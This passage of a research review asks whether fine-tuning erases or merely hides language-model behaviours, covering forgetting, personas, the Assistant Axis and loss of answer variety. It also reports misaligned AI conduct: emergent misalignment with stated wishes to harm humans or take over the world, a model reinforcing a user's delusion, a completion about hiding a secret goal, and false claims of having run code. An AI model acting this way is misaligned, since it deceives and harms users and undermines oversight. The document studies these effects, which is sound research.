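The odds of the behaviour against its alternatives start at ρ₊/ρ₋, the ratio of their prior weights. Each example of the behaviour multiplies those odds by (P₊/P₋)^K, where P₊ is the probability of the example if the behaviour is the right hypothesis, P₋ is its probability under the alternatives, and K measures how much the model learns per example. If K is 1, P₊ is 0.5 and P₋ is 0.1, each example multiplies the odds by 5, the factor used above.

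The formula distinguishes a shifted prior from a lost skill. If fine-tuning only shifts the prior, lowering ρ₊, the user needs more examples, but with enough of them p(n) still climbs to 0.5. If fine-tuning damages the skill itself, lowering P₊ from 0.5 to 0.12, the factor falls to 1.2 and p(n) can never rise above 0.12.

Arora and colleagues first tried this on small transformers trained from scratch on equal amounts of text from five different artificial random processes. They then fine-tuned the models on text from a single process and measured how well examples in the prompt brought back the other four. A little supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply towards that process and left the models' knowledge of the others mostly unchanged. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. With more fine-tuning, the per-example probabilities for the other four processes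 also fell. DPO changed more than supervised fine-tuning did, lowering these probabilities for all five processes, including the one it was supposed to promote.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three personality questionnaires. The fine-tuned version started with a lower prior for the unwanted personalities, but with enough examples both versions fully adopted them. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them, perhaps because developers use so much less computation for it than for pretraining. This is the cleanest evidence for the selection view in this literature. However, they acknowledge that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about as well, so ρ and P need not be interpreted as beliefs and knowledge. Their DPO experiment also suggests that other training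 methods can change more than the prior.

### Mistaking one task for another

A prompt can leave the task ambiguous as well as the character. Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a fine-tuned model that seems to have lost an old skill may be implicitly inferring the wrong task from the prompt. Training on one kind of task raises that task's prior probability, so the model uses the new skill where an old one is needed. If this is right, a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should bring the old skill back, because it is weak evidence for the new task.

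Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, point out that the evidence for this hypothesis came from synthetic data and small transformers. They looked for the effect in ordinary language tasks by training models of up to 13 billion parameters on one task after another. In one example that illustrates the hypothesis well, a model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and later to sort questions by topic. When they gave it a pair of sentences to judge, it answered with a topic, "Health and Wellness".

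To test whether the old skill was still there, the experimenters supplied the opening of a correct line of reasoning and let the model finish. The openings helped every model. The largest, Llama2-13B, returned to its old level when given 30% of the reasoning on one task and 40% on another, while smaller models needed 50% to 80%. Openings this long may give away the answer, however. The experimenters checked and found that only the first 20% contained no useful information. Given that 20%, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters recovered part of their performance.

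Sun and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. For each question, they ran a separate computer search for a meaningless string that would restore the right answer when added to the instruction. The search succeeded on more than 90% of the questions. They treat this as direct proof that the models had forgotten nothing, which is too strong. The strings are not ordinary prompts, and because these tasks have only two or three possible answers, a search that tailors a string to each question might lead even an untrained model to the right one.

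A simpler change to the prompt is to ask for the answer in another form. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions did worse on commonsense questions, by 3 percentage points on average, which looked like forgetting. When the experimenters asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a similar effect in models with extra training on a specialised subject. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when questioned in a chat format, largely because they responded in computer code and buried the answer in it. They seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. A claim that a model has lost an ability is therefore hard to assess unless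 it states how the testers prompted the model.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced how training on new material can hide old knowledge in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on biographies of two sets of invented people, A and B, until it knew all of them. Then they trained it only on new people, whose hometowns, employers and other details overlapped with set B's but not set A's. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As training went on, recall of set A partly returned, although no one from that set reappeared in the data. Later it declined slowly.

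The explanation comes from a much simpler network that behaves the same way. All questions about people share some structure, so each training step on a new person moves the network's internal representations of everyone in the same direction. That movement raises the scores of answers typical of the new people, whoever the question is about. This is a shifted prior in the sense used above. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the right answer still ranked first among set A's answers for most facts about set A, so the information distinguishing those facts from one another had survived.

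Once the simple network has learned the new facts, the common shift makes the new people harder to tell apart, so training reverses it. The reversal depends on a normalisation step that keeps the overall size of each representation fixed, so that a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each person. Without that step, the collapse was permanent. Small changes specific to each fact also kept accumulating and caused the slow decline at the end. Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse in the transformer, and blocking one direction of each weight update restored old facts in a language model pretrained on real text.

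When Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with new people whose details overlapped with both sets, training no longer pushed the model in one common direction, and the model forgot both sets slowly and steadily, with no recovery. A prompt could plausibly offset a shift that affects all questions alike, but it cannot recover a particular fact that has eroded. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which named the phenomenon, likewise attributes many apparent losses to the first steps of new training disturbing the link between a task and existing knowledge.

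Chat assistants are fine-tuned almost entirely on dialogues with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, so a prompt without those markers looks unlike their tuning data. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers. The model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and completed the file's technical settings, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. The researchers find that the text fine-tuned models produce outside dialogues usually resembles that of base models.

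An unfamiliar format does not always restore behaviour that fine-tuning made rare. When the same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about producing a dangerous pathogen, again with no dialogue, it changed the subject every time. Fine-tuning had evidently changed that response even in contexts far from the fine-tuning data.

### Fine-tuning as a change of character

Under the persona selection model, training examples are evidence about the Assistant, Marks and colleagues' name for the character that answers users. Training on one narrow behaviour should therefore also bring out other traits of people who behave that way.

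This explains an otherwise puzzling effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes sound code. The training examples therefore make the model more likely to take on a malicious character instead of a helpful one, and to express that character's other opinions as well.

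A variation on the experiment supports this reading. If the user's messages in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. A helpful character might write insecure code on request, for instance to assist a teacher, so the code is no longer evidence of bad intentions. If the code itself corrupted the model, it would be hard to explain why the wording of the request matters so much.

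Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they named the toxic persona, that became more active in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Turning the feature up or down made the misaligned behaviour stronger or weaker. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the training on code reactivated a type of character the model had already learned.

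Emergent misalignment bears on the retraining test because new training, rather than a prompt, produces it. It is still fairly strong evidence that villain characters survive fine-tuning. The new examples contain only flawed programs, so when the model makes speeches about ruling the world, it must be drawing on something it already had.

Prompts and training can also shift a model's activations in the same directions. Chen and colleagues identified persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. As Marks and colleagues recount, adding such a vector to the activations produces the trait. A system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), examples of the trait in a conversation, and further training can all shift the activations along that vector. If fine-tuning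 weakens a trait partly by moving activations in one direction, a prompt that moves them back can undo that part of the change.

The vectors also seem to predate fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors that the experimenters extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished model towards the same traits. They conclude that fine-tuning changes how strongly the model expresses traits it acquired in pretraining, and that most of the suppression happens during DPO. But steering requires access to the model's internals, and it can push the model harder than any prompt. A trait that returns under steering is still in the network, but a user who can only prompt the model may not be able to elicit it.

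### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, its position among the others should be measurable. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role, plus 1,200 in which the model behaved as usual.

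A second language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the experimenters discarded the answers that weren't. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per role, or two if a model played the role fully in some answers and only partly in others. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors.

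The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The models' ordinary behaviour was almost at the consultants' extreme of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in ordinary behaviour minus the average across fully played roles. This axis was close to the leading direction.

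To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers asked the models to play roles near the Assistant, such as debugger or lawyer, and then asked the models who they were. Normally Qwen said its name was Qwen and that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose instead of a human persona.

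Base models appear to have the axis already. Lu and colleagues fed the fine-tuned Gemma's answers through the base version and found almost identical leading directions in both. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when reading, but not that it would write them equally well. They also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from the fine-tuned versions, as the base models continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual calling. The axis therefore seems to start as a direction for helpful kinds of people and gain other associations, such as being an AI, during fine-tuning.

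A model can move along the axis without being asked to change character. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help. When users talked through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature, the models drifted steadily away from the Assistant. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

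In one such conversation, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and that they were uncovering a new theory of machine minds together. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it was assuring the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. When the experimenters replayed the user's messages while keeping the activations from falling below a typical value along the axis, Qwen responded with suitable caution. So the drift along the axis was part of what caused Qwen to reinforce the user's beliefs.

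The drift only partly fits the picture of context as evidence. Under the odds formula, an early message counts as much as a late one. But Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, though only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, whereas a running total of evidence would give earlier messages more weight. The effect of the latest message can't be cleanly separated from that of earlier ones, because each message also reflects the conversation that led to it.

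None of the three models was a frontier model when the study appeared, and none used extended reasoning. The simulated users may also differ from real ones. The axis is a simplification, since the directions that distinguish characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and syntax, but some features of a character may not correspond to a straight line in the activations.

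### Distress, panic and claims to have a body

Assistants sometimes show behaviour that no one seems to have trained into them. Marks and colleagues collect examples from several companies' models. Claude models have expressed distress after repeated requests for harmful material, and joy after finishing a difficult technical task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions tended to get worse when it did. Other Gemini models have shown extreme distress when struggling with hard programming tasks.

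Assistants also talk as if they were people. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business promised a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

The persona selection model easily explains this. Most of the characters in the training text are human, and a person in the assistant's situation might well panic, own a laptop or wear a blazer. A language model can also draw on machines in fiction. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, it completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI, and Anthropic is unlikely to have rewarded it. The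 internal representations behind emotional language also seem to come from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion could be detected as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of fine-tuned ones.

This evidence is weaker if fine-tuning encouraged the behaviour. The post's authors, who work at Anthropic, say they know of nothing in Claude's training that would directly encourage such expressions. For Gemini, they argue indirectly that it would be odd to reward panic that makes a model play worse. That argument is persuasive for panic, but less so for friendly, humanlike touches. People who compare answers may prefer one in which the model chuckles at their joke, and RLHF would then strengthen the habit without anyone intending it. Recent pretraining text also contains many conversations with earlier chatbots, so a new model may pick up some of these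 habits from them.

Even if all the examples come from pretraining, they show only that some other characters survive fine-tuning. Transcripts contain only what a model can still write, so if fine-tuning had destroyed nine characters in ten, people collecting surprising behaviour would find only the remaining tenth. A stray remark about a blazer also doesn't show that the model could sustain a convincing shopkeeper for a whole chapter. It would take direct measurement to tell whether fine-tuned models are as good as base models at following instructions to depart from their default.

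Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters and has no aims of its own, so understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict the whole system. At the other, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. They expect that much heavier post-training could make their account less complete, although they didn't find it a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

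One of their experiments suggests that fine-tuning also affects what a model writes in the user's turns. They wrote a message in which a user promises to assign one of two tasks by tossing a coin, with heads for a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails for one that it strongly dislikes. They cut the message off just before the result, and the model continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, so changing the speaker in a prompt doesn't necessarily remove the effects of fine-tuning.

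A model can also seem ignorant because of the character it is playing. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who truthfully denies knowing, whenever the Olympics come up. The facts remain in the network either way, and a prompt that brings back the honest Alice would recover them. If training had erased the facts, the model would give the same answer to a plain question, but changing the character would not recover them.

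## Loss of variety in a fine-tuned model's default answers

Developers deliberately train assistants not to sneer, but few want them to keep repeating the same jokes. When researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in 2023, more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. This is a clear case of mode collapse. The missing jokes are harmless and nobody taught the model to refuse them, so they are a fairly clean test of whether fine-tuning hides behaviour or removes it.

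### The first reports

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older method of producing images. It spread to language models in 2022, after experiments with text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The fine-tuned model put far more on 97 than on any other number. When asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no single answer and that each person must decide. A later check found that about a third of its replies were like this, which was lower than the first report implied but still high for a question with an obvious answer.

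Raising the temperature didn't restore variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they followed the usual pattern until they broke down into nonsense. Changing the prompt worked better. When the experimenters presented the request as a Python session with a command that prints a random integer, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than the original base model did.

OpenAI probably did not use RLHF on text-davinci-002, though many people blamed RLHF for the model's loss of variety. It used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. The model's successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not answer 97 disproportionately often. A follow-up comparison of base, supervised and RLHF models on a few prompts found no consistent ranking by entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution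 is spread. It also suggested that RLHF might reduce variety less than supervised fine-tuning because it includes a KL penalty, which supervised fine-tuning usually lacks.

That comparison looked only at the number the model would give next, so it can miss the lack of variety that users complain about. OpenAI once overtrained a GPT model to produce text with positive sentiment, and it ended every story at a wedding party, however the testers began it. The model could have had many options for each word and still ended every story the same way.

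Developers often want a narrow distribution of answers. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, it should tell every user "probably", rather than telling 80% of them "yes" and the rest "no". Narrowing the distribution is a loss only when a question has many equally good answers.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows the answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to the annotators who compare answers. Psychologists have long known that people favour familiar things, and Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tend to choose the answer that a base model rates as more probable, even when both answers are equally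 correct.

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows what this does to a model. A simple way to include the bias is to write the reward for reply y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π0(y)

where u(y) is the reply's quality, π0(y) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. The optimal tuned model multiplies π0(y) by exp(r(y)/β). The bias contributes exp(α log π0(y)/β), which is π0(y) raised to the power α/β, so

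π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for replies of equal quality, so it cancels out. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rarer replies to more common ones.

Take four equally good jokes about coffee, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.1. The power is then 4.

| Joke | Base model | Fourth power | After fine-tuning |
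|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.0256 | 72% |
| B | 30% | 0.0081 | 23% |
| C | 20% | 0.0016 | 4.5% |
| D | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.3% |

Two users who each ask for a joke will get the same one 30% of the time from the base model and 58% of the time from the tuned model. A mild bias is enough to cause this increase. Under the standard reward-model formula, an α of 0.3 means that annotators choose A over D about 60% of the time.

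All four jokes are still possible in this example. Raising the tuned probabilities to the power of one quarter and rescaling them would exactly restore the original 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Turning up the temperature doesn't achieve this in practice, because temperature acts on each token separately. Raising it to 4 would flatten the choice at every step, including mid-word steps where only one continuation makes sense, and replies would become gibberish long before joke D became common.

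GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to the training objective. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of that work, common combinations of reward and regularisation have an optimum concentrated on one or a few answers, whichever direction of KL divergence the developer uses. The formula above makes this plausible even with α at zero, because when β is small, a slight difference in reward makes the higher-reward answer nearly certain, as in the earlier example of annotators split 55 to 45. If all the jokes earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the base model's proportions, so a good joke that was rare stays rare. The reward applies to each reply separately, so there is no penalty for telling a thousand users the same joke.

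If typicality bias were the only cause of the lost variety, unbiased annotators would fix it, but on GX-Chen and colleagues' account developers would also have to change the training objective.

### Asking for several answers at once

If the model can still produce other jokes, a different prompt might elicit them. Zhang and colleagues proposed asking for a distribution instead of a single answer, with a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Repeating one typical joke five times would be a strange reply to this prompt, even though that joke is a natural reply to a request for a single one. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, without reducing the models' safety or factual accuracy. More capable models benefited more.

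Since the weights stay the same, this is good evidence that the default answers understate what the model can produce. But a doubling from a low starting point might still leave a tuned model far below its base model. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared tuned and base models directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, each in a base and an officially fine-tuned version. Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A second language model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured how widely the labels varied.

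The variety of stories increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in fine-tuned models. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation, increased the variety, but not to the base model's level. Springer and colleagues conclude that the right prompt would not fully restore the variety, but their results support this only for two sensible kinds of prompt. Still, a writer who asks a large assistant for ten different stories should expect less variety than its base model would have given.

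For some features, asking for a list recovers much more variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Names such as Elara and Elias recurred often. On average, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, the rate expected if the model chose evenly from about 14 names.

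A list of forbidden names didn't solve this. The models repeated other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. The researchers then had each model write the story with blanks for the names and propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program drew one set, which cut repetition by 89%. When the program also counted the names it had already used and favoured fresh ones, the reduction reached 95% and the chance of a match fell to 0.4%, the same as drawing from about 250 equally common names. The models had proposed all of those names, so fine-tuning hadn't removed them. But names are easy to vary, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues make no claim about plots or style.

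The format of the prompt also affects how varied the answers are. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five fine-tuned models the same instructions with and without the usual chat template and its turn markers, on nine tasks that included finishing stories and inventing news headlines. Prompts without the template gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, removing the template doubled the average difference in meaning between Llama-3-8B's continuations, from 0.19 to 0.38. Prompts that kept only the words "user" and "assistant" gave intermediate variety, and raising the temperature didn't make up for the variety lost with the full template.

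This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned models behave more like base models outside a dialogue. Some of the loss of variety therefore depends on context. Yun and colleagues can't say how much, because comparing two prompts for the same tuned model doesn't show how varied the base model's answers would have been.

### The claim that valid answers disappear

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) make the strongest statement of the opposing view. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, they write that post-training "can remove valid answer modes" from the distribution of candidate answers. They asked three pairs of base and fine-tuned models 100 open-ended questions, ten times each, and used a classifier to count how many of the ten answers were really different. They also tried three system prompts that told the tuned models to avoid obvious answers, and then retrained those models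 to give more varied answers.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, told to be unusual | Retrained for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

One example used a prompt for a monster in a game where a child falls into an underground world. The base version of Qwen3-4B produced monsters including a serpent with amethyst scales, a golem and an undead mage. The tuned version repeatedly produced a translucent spirit formed from the feelings of a lost child, with names like Hollow Echo, Hollow Glimmer and Glimmermaw.

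These figures show a severe loss of variety, but ten samples can't show that an answer is gone. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from ten samples 60% of the time. When Samuel and colleagues asked the tuned Llama model to name a combat sport ten times, it answered boxing eight times, karate once and judo once. The base models' scores may also exaggerate the loss, because base models sometimes produce incoherent text, which can count as a different answer.

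The prompting test behind the claim is also weak. All three system prompts ask for originality in general terms. The test doesn't include asking for several answers at once, supplying varied examples or dropping the chat template, all of which helped elsewhere. The small gains in the fourth column show that telling a model to be original doesn't do much, but they leave open whether another ordinary prompt would work.

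The retraining is more informative. For each prompt, Samuel and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the tuned one, and had the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. They discarded unsafe and poor answers, paired answers of similar quality, and used DPO to favour the answer in each pair that was less like the rest. One pass over 16,000 to 31,000 pairs produced the gains in the last column. The retrained models followed instructions about as well as before on most measures, and they complied with fewer harmful requests.

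Fine-tuning probably made these answers unlikely, and retraining made them likely again. The gains could in principle come from new learning, since the training data included answers from the base model. But the retrained Llama named wrestling and Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and it's hard to believe that fine-tuning had erased its knowledge of these sports. "Removed" therefore accurately describes what a user sees in ten attempts, but probably overstates the change in what the model can express.

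### Which stage of training loses the variety

Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO then reduced it. After DPO, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, all the answers to a question had the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) compared several lines of models and, according to Skobelev and colleagues, found that some lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

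Supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model's default answers less varied. When Springer and colleagues trained models on instruction data, those that fitted the data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. They attribute this to fine-tuning data covering a narrower range of subjects than pretraining text, so a model that learns the data well also learns its narrow range. Larger models fit the data better, which would explain why they lose more variety. For example, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

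Skobelev and colleagues found apparently the opposite, that supervised fine-tuning corrects mode collapse. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, and divided this by the rate in the human data the model was supposed to imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model effectively chooses among half as many answers as people do. They took four small models already fine-tuned as assistants and trained them further on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data, all four came close to 1 on every survey.

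A repeat of the experiment used people's solutions to programming problems and counted similar programs as partial matches. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did. Training moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

A theorem explains why. If C is the probability that two independent answers coincide, then

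|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people, model)

Supervised training reduces the divergence on the right. When that divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that imitates its data closely enough must also match the data's variety.

The two sets of results are consistent if we account for the data each model was trained to imitate. Thousands of survey respondents disagree with one another, so a model that learns to imitate them has to spread its answers out. Instruction data may contain just one polished answer to each prompt, and the top-rated outputs that OpenAI used for text-davinci-002 were probably similarly narrow. Differences in data could also explain why the training stage that reduces variety differs between developers. But these results don't show that survey training uncovered variety the models already had, because the models could have learned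 how opinions are distributed from the survey answers themselves.

Springer and colleagues tried to keep the base model's range of subjects while changing how the model writes. They put short labels for topic, people and events before each pretraining document, so that the model learned to produce labels as well as text. During fine-tuning, they gave the model the right labels for each answer but didn't train it to predict them. To write a story, the fine-tuned model first generates labels, much as the base model would, and then writes to fit them. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model.

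The result suggests that fine-tuning mainly narrows the subjects a model chooses, and that the model keeps most of its ability to write about others. Developers would have to include the labels from the start of pretraining, so the method can't be used to check an existing assistant.

### A narrower distribution or a different one

Typicality bias alone can make the most common answer more common, but it can't change which answer is most common. Joke A, for example, led before fine-tuning and led by more afterwards. But in the random-number experiments, the most common answer changed from 42 to 97. Typicality bias can't be the only cause there, because the order of the answers changed as well as the spread.

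Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, looked for both kinds of change on a much larger scale. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave almost 26 million responses. The tasks included gambling choices, moral dilemmas, and judging whether a string such as "bunkpunk" is an English word. Each transcript records a whole session, so a model predicting a participant's next response is given the instructions and everything the participant did earlier.

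In their main test, which uses likelihood, they fed each transcript into a model and recorded −log p for every human response, where p is the probability the model gave to that response. A lower average means better predictions. Their second test covers only experiments with a fixed set of options and measures how often the model's top choice matched the person's.

A small example shows why both tests were necessary. Suppose 60% of people answer a question with X, 30% with Y and 10% with Z.

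| Model's probabilities for X, Y and Z | Average −log p | Top choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (matches people) | 0.90 | 60% |
| 94%, 6%, 0.1% (narrower) | 1.61 | 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% (moved) | 1.11 | 30% |

The narrower model's probabilities are the matching model's raised to the fourth power and rescaled to sum to one. It scores badly on likelihood because it gives so little probability to Y and Z, which some people choose. X is still its most probable answer, so its accuracy is unchanged. So if fine-tuning only made models more deterministic, their accuracy should not fall.

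Binz and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The base model gave better likelihoods in almost every pairing, and the fine-tuned models were less accurate across families, sizes and kinds of training. Fine-tuning had evidently changed which response the models ranked first, in addition to any narrowing of their answers.

On average, models tuned to follow instructions were 0.11 standard deviations worse than base models at predicting people, and models trained for reasoning were 0.14 worse. These gaps are small, but they are growing in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models kept improving.

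The gaps between base and tuned models were largest on reasoning problems and language tasks. People often solve reasoning problems with shortcuts that lead to mistakes, and Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn these mistakes from human text and reasoning training then overwrites them. The tests can't establish that the mistakes are overwritten, because a tuned model that favours the correct answer might still give the common wrong one if a prompt told it to predict a typical participant. However, the transcripts included each person's earlier responses, and even with this evidence in the context, the tuned models predicted people less well than the base models did.

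The researchers also told the models each participant's age, gender, nationality and other details. This made almost no difference for base or tuned models, so we can learn little from it about what fine-tuning removed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more like people's. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on an earlier collection of these transcripts of human choices, predicted human responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not been trained on. The drift away from human answers therefore seems to come from what developers train assistants to do.

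## Whether a fine-tuned model still follows instructions to depart from its default

A narrow default does little harm if the model drops it on request. An assistant can suggest recipes with meat to everyone who asks for dinner ideas and still serve vegans well if it switches when they say they are vegan. Dierking and colleagues, who use this example, distinguish two effects of fine-tuning. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one viewpoint. In steerability loss, the model stops following explicit instructions to take another viewpoint. A model can have either problem without the other. Default collapse alone fits the view that fine-tuning only selects among behaviours, but steerability loss would mean that users cannot elicit some behaviours.

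### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues tested whether the same training causes both effects using CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence. For each question, one answer represents the high end of a dimension and the other the low end.

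The experimenters trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. In training, they prompted the model to answer from the perspective it would normally take, and the target answer always came from the same side. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They applied supervised fine-tuning to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its runs show the effect of further one-sided training, not the effect of first turning a base model into an assistant.

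In the steering test, the prompt stated a principle, such as putting personal autonomy first, and instructed the model to follow it without exception, even against its own preference. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under each of the two opposing principles. A model that ignores the principle scores 0%, and one that answers at random scores 25%.

Before training, Llama-3.1 passed 88% of the test questions. After 48 supervised fine-tuning updates, each on a single question, it passed 27%, and by the end of training it passed 0.9%. It now chose the trained side's answer whichever principle the prompt stated. The result was about the same for questions on work and family, topics that never came up in training.

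The models came to disregard principles even though no training example contained a principle to follow. The KL formula could not have predicted this, because it takes the rewards as given. A more varied training set, in which the right answer sometimes depended on an instruction, might have prevented it.

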